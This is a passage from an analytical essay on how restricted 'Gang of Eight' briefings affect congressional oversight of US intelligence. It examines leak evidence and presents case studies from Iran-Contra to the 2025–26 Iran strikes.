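Congress also controls the CIA's budget. The agency generally starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve. It can spend from the reserve without further approval from Congress, but it usually has to ask Congress to refill it each year. If the eight opposed an operation, they could urge the two committees not to replenish the reserve.

Refusing to refill the reserve works slowly. If the CIA began an operation in January and finished it in August, a refusal in October, when Congress next refilled the reserve, would come too late to stop it. A refusal would threaten an operation that lasted several years more seriously, but the briefed members would still need the committees' votes. They would have to tell their colleagues about the operation or ask them to cut the fund without saying why. A cut might also harm other operations that the committees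 support, because the CIA can use the reserve for more than one.

Congress has used its control of funding to halt covert actions several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*. Snider writes that after Iran-Contra the committees became more sceptical of new proposals and cut off money for some of them, which they could do because they knew about the proposals. There is no publicly known case of the eight using the reserve to stop an operation that only they had heard about.

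Even an open ban on funding can fail. In the mid-1980s Congress barred military aid to the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. White House staff then raised money for them from foreign governments and private donors, and later from secret arms sales to Iran. Both committees noticed that the contras were getting weapons from somewhere and repeatedly asked whether the United States was responsible. Officials denied it. The committees had staff, visited CIA installations in the region, and received updates every two weeks, but still did not find out. Eight members without staff would have been even less likely to find out.

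### Disclosing a secret by vote

Each chamber has a procedure for publishing classified information that its intelligence committee holds, even if the president objects:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the information came from the executive branch, which wants to keep it secret, the committee notifies the president. The Senate's rules also require notice to the majority and minority leaders.
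3. The committee may publish after five days, unless the president formally objects and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the committee may refer the question to the full chamber.

Neither chamber is known to have completed all these steps. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2022 that neither house appeared to have invoked the procedure, which is correct only if a 2018 attempt doesn't count. That year the House committee voted to release a memo, prepared for its chairman, Devin Nunes, that criticised the FBI's surveillance. The White House did not object. Its counsel, Don McGahn, treated the vote as a request for the president to declassify the memo, and the committee published it as unclassified.

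Just Security's *The White House Latest Move to Undermine Congressional Authority* called this a misreading of the law, because the committee had only asked whether the president objected and did not need his permission. The rules support that interpretation, since they let the full chamber decide after a president objects. But the memo never reached the House floor, so nobody tested what would happen if a president resisted.

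Committees have usually preferred to negotiate. When the two intelligence committees finished their joint inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, the executive branch would not clear 28 pages of their report for release. The committees waited for the intelligence agencies to review the pages and released them in 2016 with some passages blacked out. In the early 1990s, a Senate committee investigating missing American servicemen from the Vietnam War considered using the disclosure procedure but decided against it, because it would have had to identify the documents in advance, possess them, and win a vote of the full Senate. Members instead wrote to President George H. W. Bush, who ordered the documents declassified.

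These obstacles are greater after a restricted briefing. The committee must vote, so a briefed member would first have to tell the other members the secret. The two chairs have a signed copy of the presidential finding, but the other six people briefed may have only their memories. The procedure is also of little use to a member who only wants a second opinion, because it would make the secret public.

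### Whether these powers are enough

Supporters of restricted briefings argue that the eight have plenty of power. They can take their concerns to the president or to the leaders of Congress, and can withhold funding until the executive branch changes course. Hoekstra called it "nuts" for colleagues to say "I couldn't do anything."

He had a point, since no statute stopped those members from objecting or from telling their committees. The Democrats who said secrecy had prevented them from opposing the surveillance programme were also, as Clark notes, defending themselves against criticism that they should have done more. Some may have used the restrictions as an excuse.

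A member has to understand an operation before deciding whether to oppose it. A member without notes or advisers must work out during the briefing whether the operation is lawful, whether it is likely to succeed and what officials have left out. Most of what the member hears will come from people who want the operation to continue.

Few members of Congress have national security expertise when they are elected, and they rarely have time to follow daily developments, according to L. Britt Snider's *Sharing Secrets With Lawmakers* (1997). Snider, a former general counsel of the Senate Intelligence Committee, interviewed more than 50 legislators, aides and officials for the CIA monograph. In 1995 each intelligence committee received about 5,000 intelligence publications, most of which nobody read. Members who learned what the reports contained usually did so because an aide had briefed them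 or picked out something of interest.

Party leaders, who hold four of the eight seats, had even less time. Snider found that they rarely got involved in intelligence matters themselves, though Speaker Newt Gingrich met the CIA director regularly. Each leader typically had an aide who kept up with the intelligence committee's work and passed on what mattered. A restricted briefing therefore goes to some of the busiest people in Congress and leaves out the aides they normally rely on.

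Snider's interviews are almost 30 years old and mostly concern routine reports and briefings. A leader the White House has summoned to hear about a secret operation will probably pay closer attention. His evidence also suggests that fuller access does not guarantee better oversight. The analysts he interviewed thought few members changed their minds after a briefing. In 1996 the Senate committee's chairman publicly criticised the defence secretary for failing to act on warnings about Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia where a bomb had killed 19 American servicemen. The committee had received the same reports before the attack and done nothing with them.

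How much a member loses by having no adviser depends on the subject. Most legislators can understand without help that a rescue mission might get people killed. But they need a specialist to judge whether a surveillance programme complies with a complicated statute, or whether an AI company's new security measures would stop its employees from copying a model's weights.

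## How often Congress leaks

Presidents who withhold secrets from Congress usually say that Congress cannot keep them. In January 2026, the Trump administration did not notify Congress before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that advance notice would have endangered the mission, and President Trump said that "Congress has a tendency to leak", according to Michigan Public (2026).

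Some legislators and aides have leaked secrets, but executive branch officials seem to leak far more. There is much less evidence on whether briefing eight legislators, instead of two full committees, makes a leak less likely.

### The Senate committee's count of 1986

The most specific figure for Congress's share of leaks comes from an unpublished Senate Intelligence Committee study. The committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers during the first six months of 1986 and attributed 9% of them, or about 13, to Congress. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a law professor's study of government leaks, takes these figures from a July 1987 *Washington Post* article headlined "Executive Branch Leads the Leakers".

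Nobody outside the committee can check how it decided where each story came from. Reporters protect their sources, and a story that looks like a leak may combine several conversations with public documents. Small errors would matter, because if 13 of the stories the committee blamed on the executive branch actually came from Congress, Congress's true share would be about 18%.

The committee also had a stake in the answer, because William Casey, the CIA director, had repeatedly accused it of disclosing secrets. Its chairman, Dave Durenberger, replied in a speech in Chicago on 4 April 1986, in the middle of the period the study covers. *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* (Engelberg, 1986) reports that he said executive branch officials were largely to blame for leaks, and that no group in Congress or the administration protected secrets more carefully than his committee.

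The Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized* lists several of Durenberger's examples, including President Reagan's public remark that he favoured covert support for rebels in Angola. Durenberger also cited a *Washington Times* story, based on leaks, that the United States had a "mole" in Nicaragua's government. Two weeks later Nicaragua arrested three low-level officials and charged them with cooperating with the CIA. The timing shows why intelligence officers worry about leaks from anyone, though it does not prove that the story led to the arrests.

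Even if the 9% figure is accurate, it does not show that legislators are more trustworthy than officials. The executive branch employs or contracts nearly all of the country's millions of clearance holders, so Congress could account for 9% of leaks and still leak more per person. But per-person rates are misleading too, because most clearance holders never see anything a newspaper would print. A fair comparison would need the number of people in each branch who knew each leaked secret, and no such count seems to exist.

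### What insiders report

Leaking is common among senior people in Washington. In the mid-1980s Harvard's Kennedy School surveyed current and former senior officials, nearly all from the executive branch, and 42% of those who replied said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. Only half of those surveyed replied, and the question did not single out classified information. Pozen reports that journalists and officials have consistently said that leaders leak more than junior staff. Senior officials know reporters and can gain from a well-placed story, while career employees have little to gain and could lose their jobs.

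Kathleen Clark's warning that members are a greater risk than aides fits this pattern. She based it on the history of congressional disclosures she compiled for *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight*. That history also suggests that Congress as a whole leaks far less than the executive branch. Pozen called this the most careful study he had seen, though still based on anecdotes.

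Clark's method may exaggerate the gap between members and aides. A history of cases can include only leaks that somebody noticed and traced, and a senator who discusses a secret in a speech is much easier to identify than an aide who calls a reporter. Still, members have stronger motives to leak, because they want attention for their positions and the Constitution protects what they say in either chamber.

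Snider heard about one member with no background in national security who told an intelligence analyst after a briefing that the public needed to know what he had just told her. When he reminded her that it was classified, she replied, "Well, I'm declassifying it." Her staff talked her out of it. A briefing without aides leaves out the people most likely to stop a member from making this mistake.

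Intelligence agency employees gave Congress "high marks" for protecting intelligence when Snider interviewed them for his 1997 monograph. Apart from a few well-known and rather old cases, none could name an instance in which a member or aide had compromised a secret, and none thought the problem serious enough to justify telling Congress less. This is useful evidence because the employees had little reason to flatter Congress. But they could report only the leaks they knew about. Snider found that leakers were rarely identified, and one congressional aide compared the rules to a speed limit that no police enforce.

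A more recent account is less favourable to Congress. A former CIA official told The Intercept, for *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*, that colleagues broadly agreed that leaks were coming largely from the House Intelligence Committee, not from the CIA. The official was describing a period of frequent leaks about the investigation into Russia and Trump's 2016 campaign. This is one person's memory of what colleagues believed, and CIA employees would naturally prefer to blame someone else.

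Official statistics do not show how often Congress leaks. Agencies referred 120 media leaks to the Justice Department in 2017, 88 in 2018 and 71 in 2019, but a referral does not identify the leaker. The CIA made 75 of the 2017 referrals, mostly for leaks from before Trump took office, so some of that year's increase came from the CIA going back over old cases.

Prosecutions are an even poorer guide to how often Congress leaks. By 2013 the government had brought roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in its entire history. Pozen put the indictment rate below 0.3%, even counting only leaks that agencies had referred or officials had documented publicly. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) describes 16 notable prosecutions of leakers, nearly all of them employees, contractors or service members of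 the executive branch. In October 2026 the FBI arrested another contractor, who had a top secret clearance, and charged him with passing intelligence reports to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026).

These cases partly reflect whom the government can catch and charge. Agencies log which employees open a document, so those employees are easier to trace than a legislator who heard the same facts in a meeting. Law enforcement officials told Engelberg in 1986 that the FBI disliked leak inquiries, which rarely led to arrests and sometimes implicated high-ranking officials.

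Pozen warns that reliable data on leaks are even harder to find for Congress than for the executive branch, and that officials who blame Congress may be diverting attention from their own leaking. Clark's cases, the Senate count and the agencies' own employees all indicate that most leaks come from the executive branch, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Nobody knows whether a legislator is more likely to leak a secret than an official who also knows it.

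### The best-known accusations

Fox News' *Congressional Leaks* describes five of the eight cases below.

| Year | Person | Alleged disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Michael Harrington, House member | Secret CIA activities in Chile | House ethics committee dismissed the charges |
| 1987 | Patrick Leahy, senator | Draft of the Senate Intelligence Committee's Iran-Contra report | Admitted showing it to a reporter; left the committee |
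| 1987 | Dave Durenberger, senator | US recruitment of spies | Senate Ethics Committee declined to investigate |
| 1987 | George Brown, House member | Capabilities of military satellites | Quit the House Intelligence Committee, calling the criticism unwarranted |
| 1995 | Robert Torricelli, House member | CIA operations in Guatemala | House ethics committee exonerated him |
| 2002 | Richard Shelby, senator | Messages intercepted just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Denied it; prosecutors brought no charges, and the Senate Ethics Committee dropped the case |
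| 2017 | Devin Nunes, House member | Surveillance reports mentioning members of Trump's campaign | House ethics committee cleared him |
| 2018 | James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's security director | Information given to reporters | Pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters; prosecutors did not charge him with leaking secrets |

Only Leahy and Wolfe admitted any wrongdoing. That does not clear the others, because members of the ethics committees may be reluctant to punish a colleague. But several accusations came from administrations that the accused member had annoyed. Brown said he had discussed satellites without trouble before he joined the Intelligence Committee.

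Others besides Leahy were careless with the Iran-Contra report. Several versions circulated before the committee finished its work, and Durenberger gave the findings to Reagan, according to TIME. There have since been rumours of worse leaks by Leahy. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2006), an article on a military affairs site, repeats some of these, including one about a source's death for which its only attribution is "is said to".

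Keeping Torricelli out of classified briefings might not have prevented his disclosure. He said his information came from outside the Intelligence Committee. A later CIA investigation found serious wrongdoing by the agency. Wolfe's case is a better argument for caution about staff, because he had handled the committee's secrets for decades and was responsible for protecting them.

A 1988 leak shows how hard it can be to tell which branch is responsible. *The Washington Post* reported that Reagan had authorised covert action to help oust Noriega. A senior White House aide said this proved that "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". Boren, the Senate Intelligence Committee's Democratic chairman, and William Cohen, its senior Republican, replied that reporters had asked them about the operation before the committee was briefed. They accused the administration of planting the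 story to make the committee look unreliable.

According to *TIME*, editors at the *Post* gave a third account, in which they heard that officials were briefing Congress and then got the story from sources in both branches. *TIME* thought the most likely motive for the leak was to reassure Noriega's opponents in Panama that the United States had not abandoned them. If the editors were right, news of the briefing prompted the reporting. A smaller briefing might attract less notice, but reporters also watch the eight leaders.

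### What the Gang of Eight has kept secret

There is no well-documented case of a leak that investigators traced to a Gang of Eight briefing. The closest case may be that of Jim Wright, who was one of the eight as Speaker of the House. In September 1988 he publicly disclosed confidential information about CIA activities in Nicaragua. House members argued over the disclosure for days, as entries under the Congressional Record's *Classified Information* heading show. But Wright could have learned the information elsewhere, and nothing public ties it to a restricted briefing.

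Details of a more recent briefing have also reached the press. On 24 February 2026 Rubio and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, briefed the eight about a possible attack on Iran. They discussed the intelligence, the possible timing and a diplomatic way out. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relayed this account from *The New York Times*. According to the same account, Rubio did not mention that the administration was considering removing Iran's leadership. The source could have been a legislator, an aide or someone on the administration's side of the call.

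The attack itself seems to have stayed secret where it mattered. Rubio called the eight again shortly before the 28 February strikes and reached seven, according to a White House statement in Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* contrasts this with the Maduro raid eight weeks earlier, when the administration said telling anyone in Congress was too dangerous.

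This was an easy test because the eight had to keep the secret for only four days, and the final notice probably for only hours. Much of the world also already expected an attack. On the day of the briefing, The National (2026) reported that military experts thought the United States was ready to strike.

The warrantless surveillance programme under George W. Bush was a harder test. It stayed secret until *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. Rockefeller objected to it in 2003 but kept it secret for more than two years, even though exposing it would have embarrassed a president from the other party. This is probably the best public evidence that members of so small a group can stay silent. It is also an uncomfortable example, because many people later thought Congress should have challenged the programme.

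The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden would be another good example, but accounts conflict on whether the Gang of Eight knew about it beforehand. The National reports that President Obama briefed them before the raid. Point of Order, published four months after the raid, says the president withheld prior notice. Some leaders may have known about the search for bin Laden but not about the plan or date of the raid, which would partly reconcile the two accounts.

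### The Iran damage assessment of 2025

On 21 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. Within about a day, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, used satellite photographs to prepare a preliminary assessment, in which it had low confidence. Late on 23 June, officials posted the assessment on CAPNET, a system for sharing classified information with Congress. The next afternoon CNN, followed by *The New York Times*, reported that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months.

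The administration decided to post less on CAPNET, and the FBI opened an investigation. "Almost as soon as we put the information on CAPNET, it leaks," an administration source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025). But Good Morning America (2025) reported that the administration had not publicly alleged that CAPNET was the source of the leak.

The timing suggests that the leak came from Congress, but people in the executive branch had the assessment first and could have leaked it as soon as it was ready, which is also when officials would have posted it for Congress. Reporters were bound to be interested in an assessment that contradicted the president, whoever held it.

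Reactions in Congress mostly followed party lines. *Trump stops sharing* (Neukam, Solender and Santaliz, 2025) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson accusing Democrats of offering classified documents for others to view. Dick Durbin, a senior Democratic senator, thought the White House resented the leak because it cast doubt on the president's claim of success. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the leak investigated but called it unacceptable to cut off Congress over "unsubstantiated speculation".

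Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the same committee and a former FBI agent, said that officials were often afraid to testify honestly because they did not trust Congress to keep quiet. If so, a reputation for leaking harms oversight even when officials attend every briefing the law requires.

On 27 June the House committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, and Himes jointly asked the attorney general and the FBI director in a letter to investigate the leak and prosecute any culprit they found. Crawford and Himes (2025) knew of no evidence about who the source was. They promised to review their committee's security controls in consultation with executive branch experts, and said they expected the agencies to keep sharing reports in full and on time. Their response was better than cutting access because it could reduce the risk of leaks from Congress without assuming that this one came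 from there.

Congress is not always told about leak investigations. In September 2026 Jason Crow, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that he and his colleagues had received no information about a sweeping leak inquiry by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He called it part of an "effort to create fear", according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation* (2026).

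Two months later *The New York Times* reported what intelligence officials had told congressional aides about a Chinese woman who was having an affair with the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. She had helped run Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The officials had briefed the intelligence committees' staff and aides to the leaders of both chambers. Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026), which quotes the story, does not identify who described the briefing. The officials had spoken only "in broad terms", so the disclosure may have done little harm, but an agency that wanted to exclude aides from the next briefing could easily cite it.

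### Eight legislators or fifty

Nobody knows how likely any person is to leak, but an illustrative calculation shows when a smaller briefing helps. If each of the *n* people who know a secret independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

With 8 people this comes to about 4% a year, and with 50 people to about 22%. Fifty is roughly the size of the two intelligence committees plus the four party leaders. Legislators are never the only people who know, so the next table adds the officials who already know the secret.

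| Officials who already know | Chance of a leak in a year if 8 legislators also know | If 50 legislators also know | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 26.0% | 17.3 |
| 100 | 41.8% | 52.9% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 92.2% | 93.7% | 1.5 |

If only ten officials know a secret, briefing 50 legislators instead of eight triples the risk of a leak. But if 500 officials know, a leak is likely anyway and the extra legislators hardly matter. This reasoning underlies the 1991 expectation that a president who restricts knowledge in Congress will also restrict it in the executive branch.

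Over four years, the chance that at least one legislator leaks rises to about 15% in a group of eight and about 63% in a group of 50. The case for a small group is therefore stronger for a secret that must last for years than for one about a raid next week, unless a leak before the raid would lead to deaths. But Congress also has more reason and more time to supervise a programme that runs for years.

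People are not all equally likely to leak. Pozen and Clark both found that leaks come disproportionately from senior people, and the Gang of Eight are among the most senior politicians in the country, with excellent access to reporters. They may be more likely to leak than the average committee member, but they also have more to lose and may have more experience keeping secrets.

People's decisions to leak also aren't independent. A programme that looks illegal gives everyone who knows about it a reason to talk at the same time. When more people know, a leaker is also harder to identify, which could embolden all of them. But fuller access can sometimes reduce leaks. One aide told Snider that people had less need to leak if Congress and the agencies agreed on what members could use in public, and if that material was enough for both sides of an argument.

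The calculation also leaves out accidental disclosures by members and foreign spying, which can include stealing documents from a badly protected office or computer. Briefing eight people orally in a secure room reduces the risk of theft more than the risk of deliberate leaks, because there are fewer copies to steal. But the committees could get some of the same protection by letting all their members read a single copy in a secure room.

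### Whether the restriction itself prevents leaks

The absence of a proven leak from a Gang of Eight briefing is weak evidence that the restriction works. Most leakers are never identified, so a leak from one of the eight could easily have gone unattributed. Presidents also choose which secrets to restrict. If they choose secrets that few officials know, fewer will leak even if the number of legislators briefed makes no difference.

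A fair test would compare similar secrets, some shared with only the eight and others with the full committees, and count how many of each leaked over the same period. The public does not know how many presidential findings went to each group, how long the operations lasted or how many officials knew about them. Some of this information is in the records that section 3093 requires presidents to keep. A researcher with the right clearances could compare those records with known disclosures, but the sources of many leaks would remain unknown.

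For now, the main argument for the restriction is that telling fewer legislators leaves fewer opportunities for a leak. That could matter a lot when only a handful of officials know the secret. But no public evidence shows that the full committees leak often enough to justify excluding them from a secret that hundreds of officials already share.

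## Cases in which restricted briefings weakened oversight

A restricted briefing may prevent leaks, but it also leaves fewer legislators to notice that an operation is illegal or unwise. Officials can weaken oversight by telling legislators nothing, or too little to judge what the government is doing. Even legislators who know enough to object may have no practical way to change anything. These failures need different remedies. For example, a law requiring earlier notice would not help a senator who already knows about a programme but cannot ask a lawyer whether it is legal.

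### Arms for Iran

President Reagan told nobody in Congress about his secret arms sales to Iran, even though Congress had created the option in 1980 of telling only the Gang of Eight.

In 1985 the Reagan administration approved Israeli deliveries of American-made missiles to Iran, which was at war with Iraq. Officials hoped to build ties with moderates in Tehran and to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon by Iranian-backed militants. The CIA helped with a delivery that November before Reagan signed a finding. On 5 December he signed one intended to approve the agency's role retroactively. On 17 January 1986 he signed another, for direct American sales, and ordered the CIA director not to report it to Congress until he gave further instructions. That order was still in force when a Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings on 3 November, 290 days later.

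When Congress required notice "in a timely fashion", it appears to have had in mind a short period of extra security at the start of an operation, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 1986, Charles Cooper defended Reagan's silence about the dealings with Iran by arguing that the president could wait as long as notice might endanger the operation or the hostages. The dealings continued until the press exposed them, so by this reasoning Reagan never had to notify Congress before then. The argument lets a president keep Congress uninformed for longer when a covert action lasts longer.

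The danger to the hostages was real, but it is hard to see why eight congressional leaders would have been a greater risk than the others who knew about the sales. They included Iranian officials, the Israeli government and several private arms dealers. One of the dealers, the Iranian middleman Manucher Ghorbanifar, failed a CIA lie-detector test in the same month that Reagan approved direct sales.

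Telling the eight might not have stopped the sales. The secretaries of state and defence opposed them, and Reagan went ahead anyway. But congressional leaders would have had more reason than his own staff to ask awkward questions, such as who was handling the money. On 25 November 1986 the attorney general, Edwin Meese, announced that some of the proceeds had gone to the contras in Nicaragua. The policy did not achieve its aim in Lebanon, where militants released three American hostages during the dealings but seized three more.

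Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, but neither that reform nor the 1991 law on covert action settled how long a president may wait before notifying Congress.

### Warrantless surveillance

George W. Bush's surveillance programme began in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The National Security Agency intercepted communications of people it linked to terrorism, including some to or from the United States, without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally required.

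Officials began briefing the leaders of the intelligence committees the same month. The White House later said it had briefed the Gang of Eight more than 12 times, which gave those members chances to raise concerns. The Belfer Center reports that some of the eight disputed this. In the account summarised by Balkinization, Jane Harman recalled hearing only the programme's basic outlines and an assurance that the Justice Department's most senior officials reviewed its legality every 45 to 60 days.

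Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney by hand on 17 July 2003, after a briefing on the surveillance programme for the four committee leaders. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult staff or counsel, felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. The surveillance continued after his letter, a copy of which he put in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

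When Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, accused him of feigning helplessness. Roberts said that senators had considerable power over the executive branch and that Rockefeller had never raised such an objection with him. The criticism is partly fair, because Rockefeller could have pressed Roberts or tried to tell the committee. But he would first have needed to know whether his suspicions were justified, and he had written to Cheney because he could not find out.

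In March 2004 the Justice Department's new leaders refused to certify the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme because they thought part of it lacked a legal basis. The White House summoned the congressional leaders for a briefing. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, testified in 2007 that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue, but several of the people he had briefed denied it. Members who cannot take notes at a briefing have little evidence to support their account if it is disputed three years later.

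*The New York Times* revealed the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed it the next day.

In an analysis dated 18 January 2006, the Congressional Research Service concluded that if the eavesdropping programme counted as intelligence collection and not covert action, leaving out the rest of the committees from the briefings "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". The programme was much closer to collection, because it was run by an agency whose job is to collect intelligence.

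Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House committee, accused the research service of bias. But Mike DeWine, a Republican on the Senate committee who soon introduced a bill to authorise such surveillance, read the statute the same way the service did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS, NSA and the Question of Congressional Notification*, he said the eight had no statutory authority outside covert action. Gonzales, by then attorney general, relied instead on the "due regard" clause. The administration also said that briefing a few leaders was common practice for such activities.

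The full committees received briefings in May 2006, just before the Senate committee questioned Michael Hayden, who had run the programme, about his nomination to lead the CIA. In January 2007 the administration placed the surveillance under the authority of the FISA court. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer one in July 2008. The 2008 law let the government target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each, under procedures that the court reviewed. It also gave immunity from lawsuits to telephone companies that had helped with the original programme.

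Congress thus approved much of what Bush had done without its permission. That makes the secrecy look more damaging. If legislators were willing to accept such surveillance in 2008, they would probably have accepted it in the autumn of 2001, when they were passing counter-terrorism laws by large majorities. The programme would have had a secure legal basis from the start. However, by 2008 the agency depended on the programme and the companies faced large claims, so Congress may have accepted what it would have restricted more tightly in 2001.

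The government's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, a related programme, complicates the argument for telling more members. In 2009 and again in 2011, the government prepared documents about it for all members of Congress to read in secure conditions. Jerry Nadler, a House Democrat, knew enough in 2009 to write to the Justice Department about it. But Congress renewed the underlying law and ended the bulk collection only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, made the programme public. Letting every member read about the programme created little pressure for change while they could not discuss it in public.

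### CIA detention and interrogation

In August 2002 the CIA began using harsh techniques on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. Interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month, pouring water over his covered face to make him feel he was drowning.

The CIA first briefed the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, on its "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 4 September 2002. It briefed their Senate counterparts, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, on 27 September. The agency had used the techniques before either briefing, so none of the four had a chance to object first.

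Harman, who succeeded Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat, attended a briefing in February 2003. On 10 February she wrote to the CIA's general counsel to ask whether the president had approved the interrogation techniques, and urged the agency not to destroy its videotapes of Abu Zubaydah. The reply did not answer her question about the president. The CIA destroyed the tapes in November 2005. Harman knew enough to identify evidence that later investigators would want, and she objected in writing to its destruction, but she could not prevent it.

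Other leaders later disagreed about what they had heard. In May 2009 Pelosi, by then Speaker, said the CIA had told her in 2002 that it was not using waterboarding, and accused the agency of misleading Congress. Leon Panetta, the CIA director and a fellow Democrat, told his staff that records from the time showed officers had truthfully described the techniques used on Abu Zubaydah. Pelosi also acknowledged that an aide who had attended a briefing for Harman told her about waterboarding in early 2003. She had left the committee leadership by then, but was still one of the eight as leader of the House Democrats.

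The CIA's records were not wholly reliable either. The agency said it had briefed Graham on four dates. Graham, who was known for recording his daily activities in notebooks, checked them against the agency's list and found that three of the briefings had not happened. The agency conceded the error. Few members keep such detailed diaries, so an agreed record of each briefing would be useful, if only to show what officials had disclosed.

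Most members of the two intelligence committees were first officially told about the interrogation programme on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush told the public about the CIA's secret prisons. The Senate had already voted 90 to 9 to ban cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners, and nearly all those senators voted without an official account of what the CIA was doing.

Members pushed for a stricter rule once they knew more. In February 2008 Congress passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the army's manual, but Bush vetoed it. Barack Obama imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009, and Congress wrote it into law in 2015. News reports and public anger also contributed to these changes, but the committees could hardly have proposed limits on techniques that most of their members had not heard about.

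In December 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation, which concluded that the CIA had avoided or impeded congressional oversight and had given Congress inaccurate information about how harsh and how useful its interrogations were. In 2002 the agency had not answered Senator Graham's requests for more information, and CIA officials noted in internal messages that he would soon leave the committee. Briefing the full committee from 2006 did not end the inaccuracies, but it gave the committee enough votes and staff to investigate.

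The CIA replied that it had made serious mistakes, especially early on, but had not systematically and intentionally misled Congress. It said the White House had imposed the limits on access, but that does not show the limits were justified. Republicans on the committee dissented from the report, partly because its investigators had not interviewed the officials involved. The lack of interviews weakens the report's conclusions about what officials intended, but it matters much less for the chronology, which rests on the agency's documents.

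### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 were mostly about open military operations, and the president cannot use the covert action statute to limit who hears about these. The main law on such operations is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours. Presidents usually tell at least the Gang of Eight in advance, and PolitiFact called it unusual not to.

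| Operation | Told beforehand | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, 21 June 2025 | Republican leaders; by some accounts the Senate's Democratic leader, briefly | Most of the Democrats among the eight |
| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, 3 January 2026 | Nobody in Congress | Leaders by telephone, then the eight in person on 5 January |
| War on Iran, from 28 February 2026 | All eight in a briefing on 24 February; seven again by telephone | The armed services committees, after the strikes began |

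In June 2025 the White House treated the two parties differently when it notified Congress about the bombing of Iran. It briefed House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senate Intelligence Committee Chairman Tom Cotton, all Republicans, before the attack. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer got only a perfunctory call shortly before the news became public. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, learned of the strikes from social media. These details come from *Trump's go-it-alone strategy on Iran risks dividing an already split Congress* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Arab News.

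Officials gave other accounts. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the administration made "bipartisan courtesy calls" and reached Schumer before the strikes, but the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, only afterwards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that officials notified members "after the planes were safely out", according to PolitiFact. His statement is hard to reconcile with the news report or Leavitt's account. But neither of those suggests that Democrats received the same briefing as Republicans.

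Johnson defended the president by saying that the danger was too urgent to wait for Congress to act. Urgency might explain why the White House did not seek a vote, but not why it briefed only Republicans. Secrecy would explain that only if Democrats were more likely to leak, and the administration produced no evidence that they were. Briefing only Republicans also put them at political risk, since they alone might be blamed if the operation failed.

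Three days after the strikes on Iran, the Trump administration cancelled a briefing for the House. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration Canceling Congressional Briefing on Iran* (2025) said officials had still not given the Gang of Eight a classified briefing, despite repeated requests.

### Boat strikes and the Venezuela raid

In September 2025 US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that the administration said were carrying drugs. By 24 October they had carried out ten strikes and killed at least 43 people. That day Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that the government had broken its duty to keep their committees "fully and currently informed" about the intelligence agencies' part in the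 strikes. According to the Office of Mark Warner's *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency* (2025), they asked whether the agencies' own lawyers had examined the legality of the strikes, and what consequences employees who supported the strikes might face.

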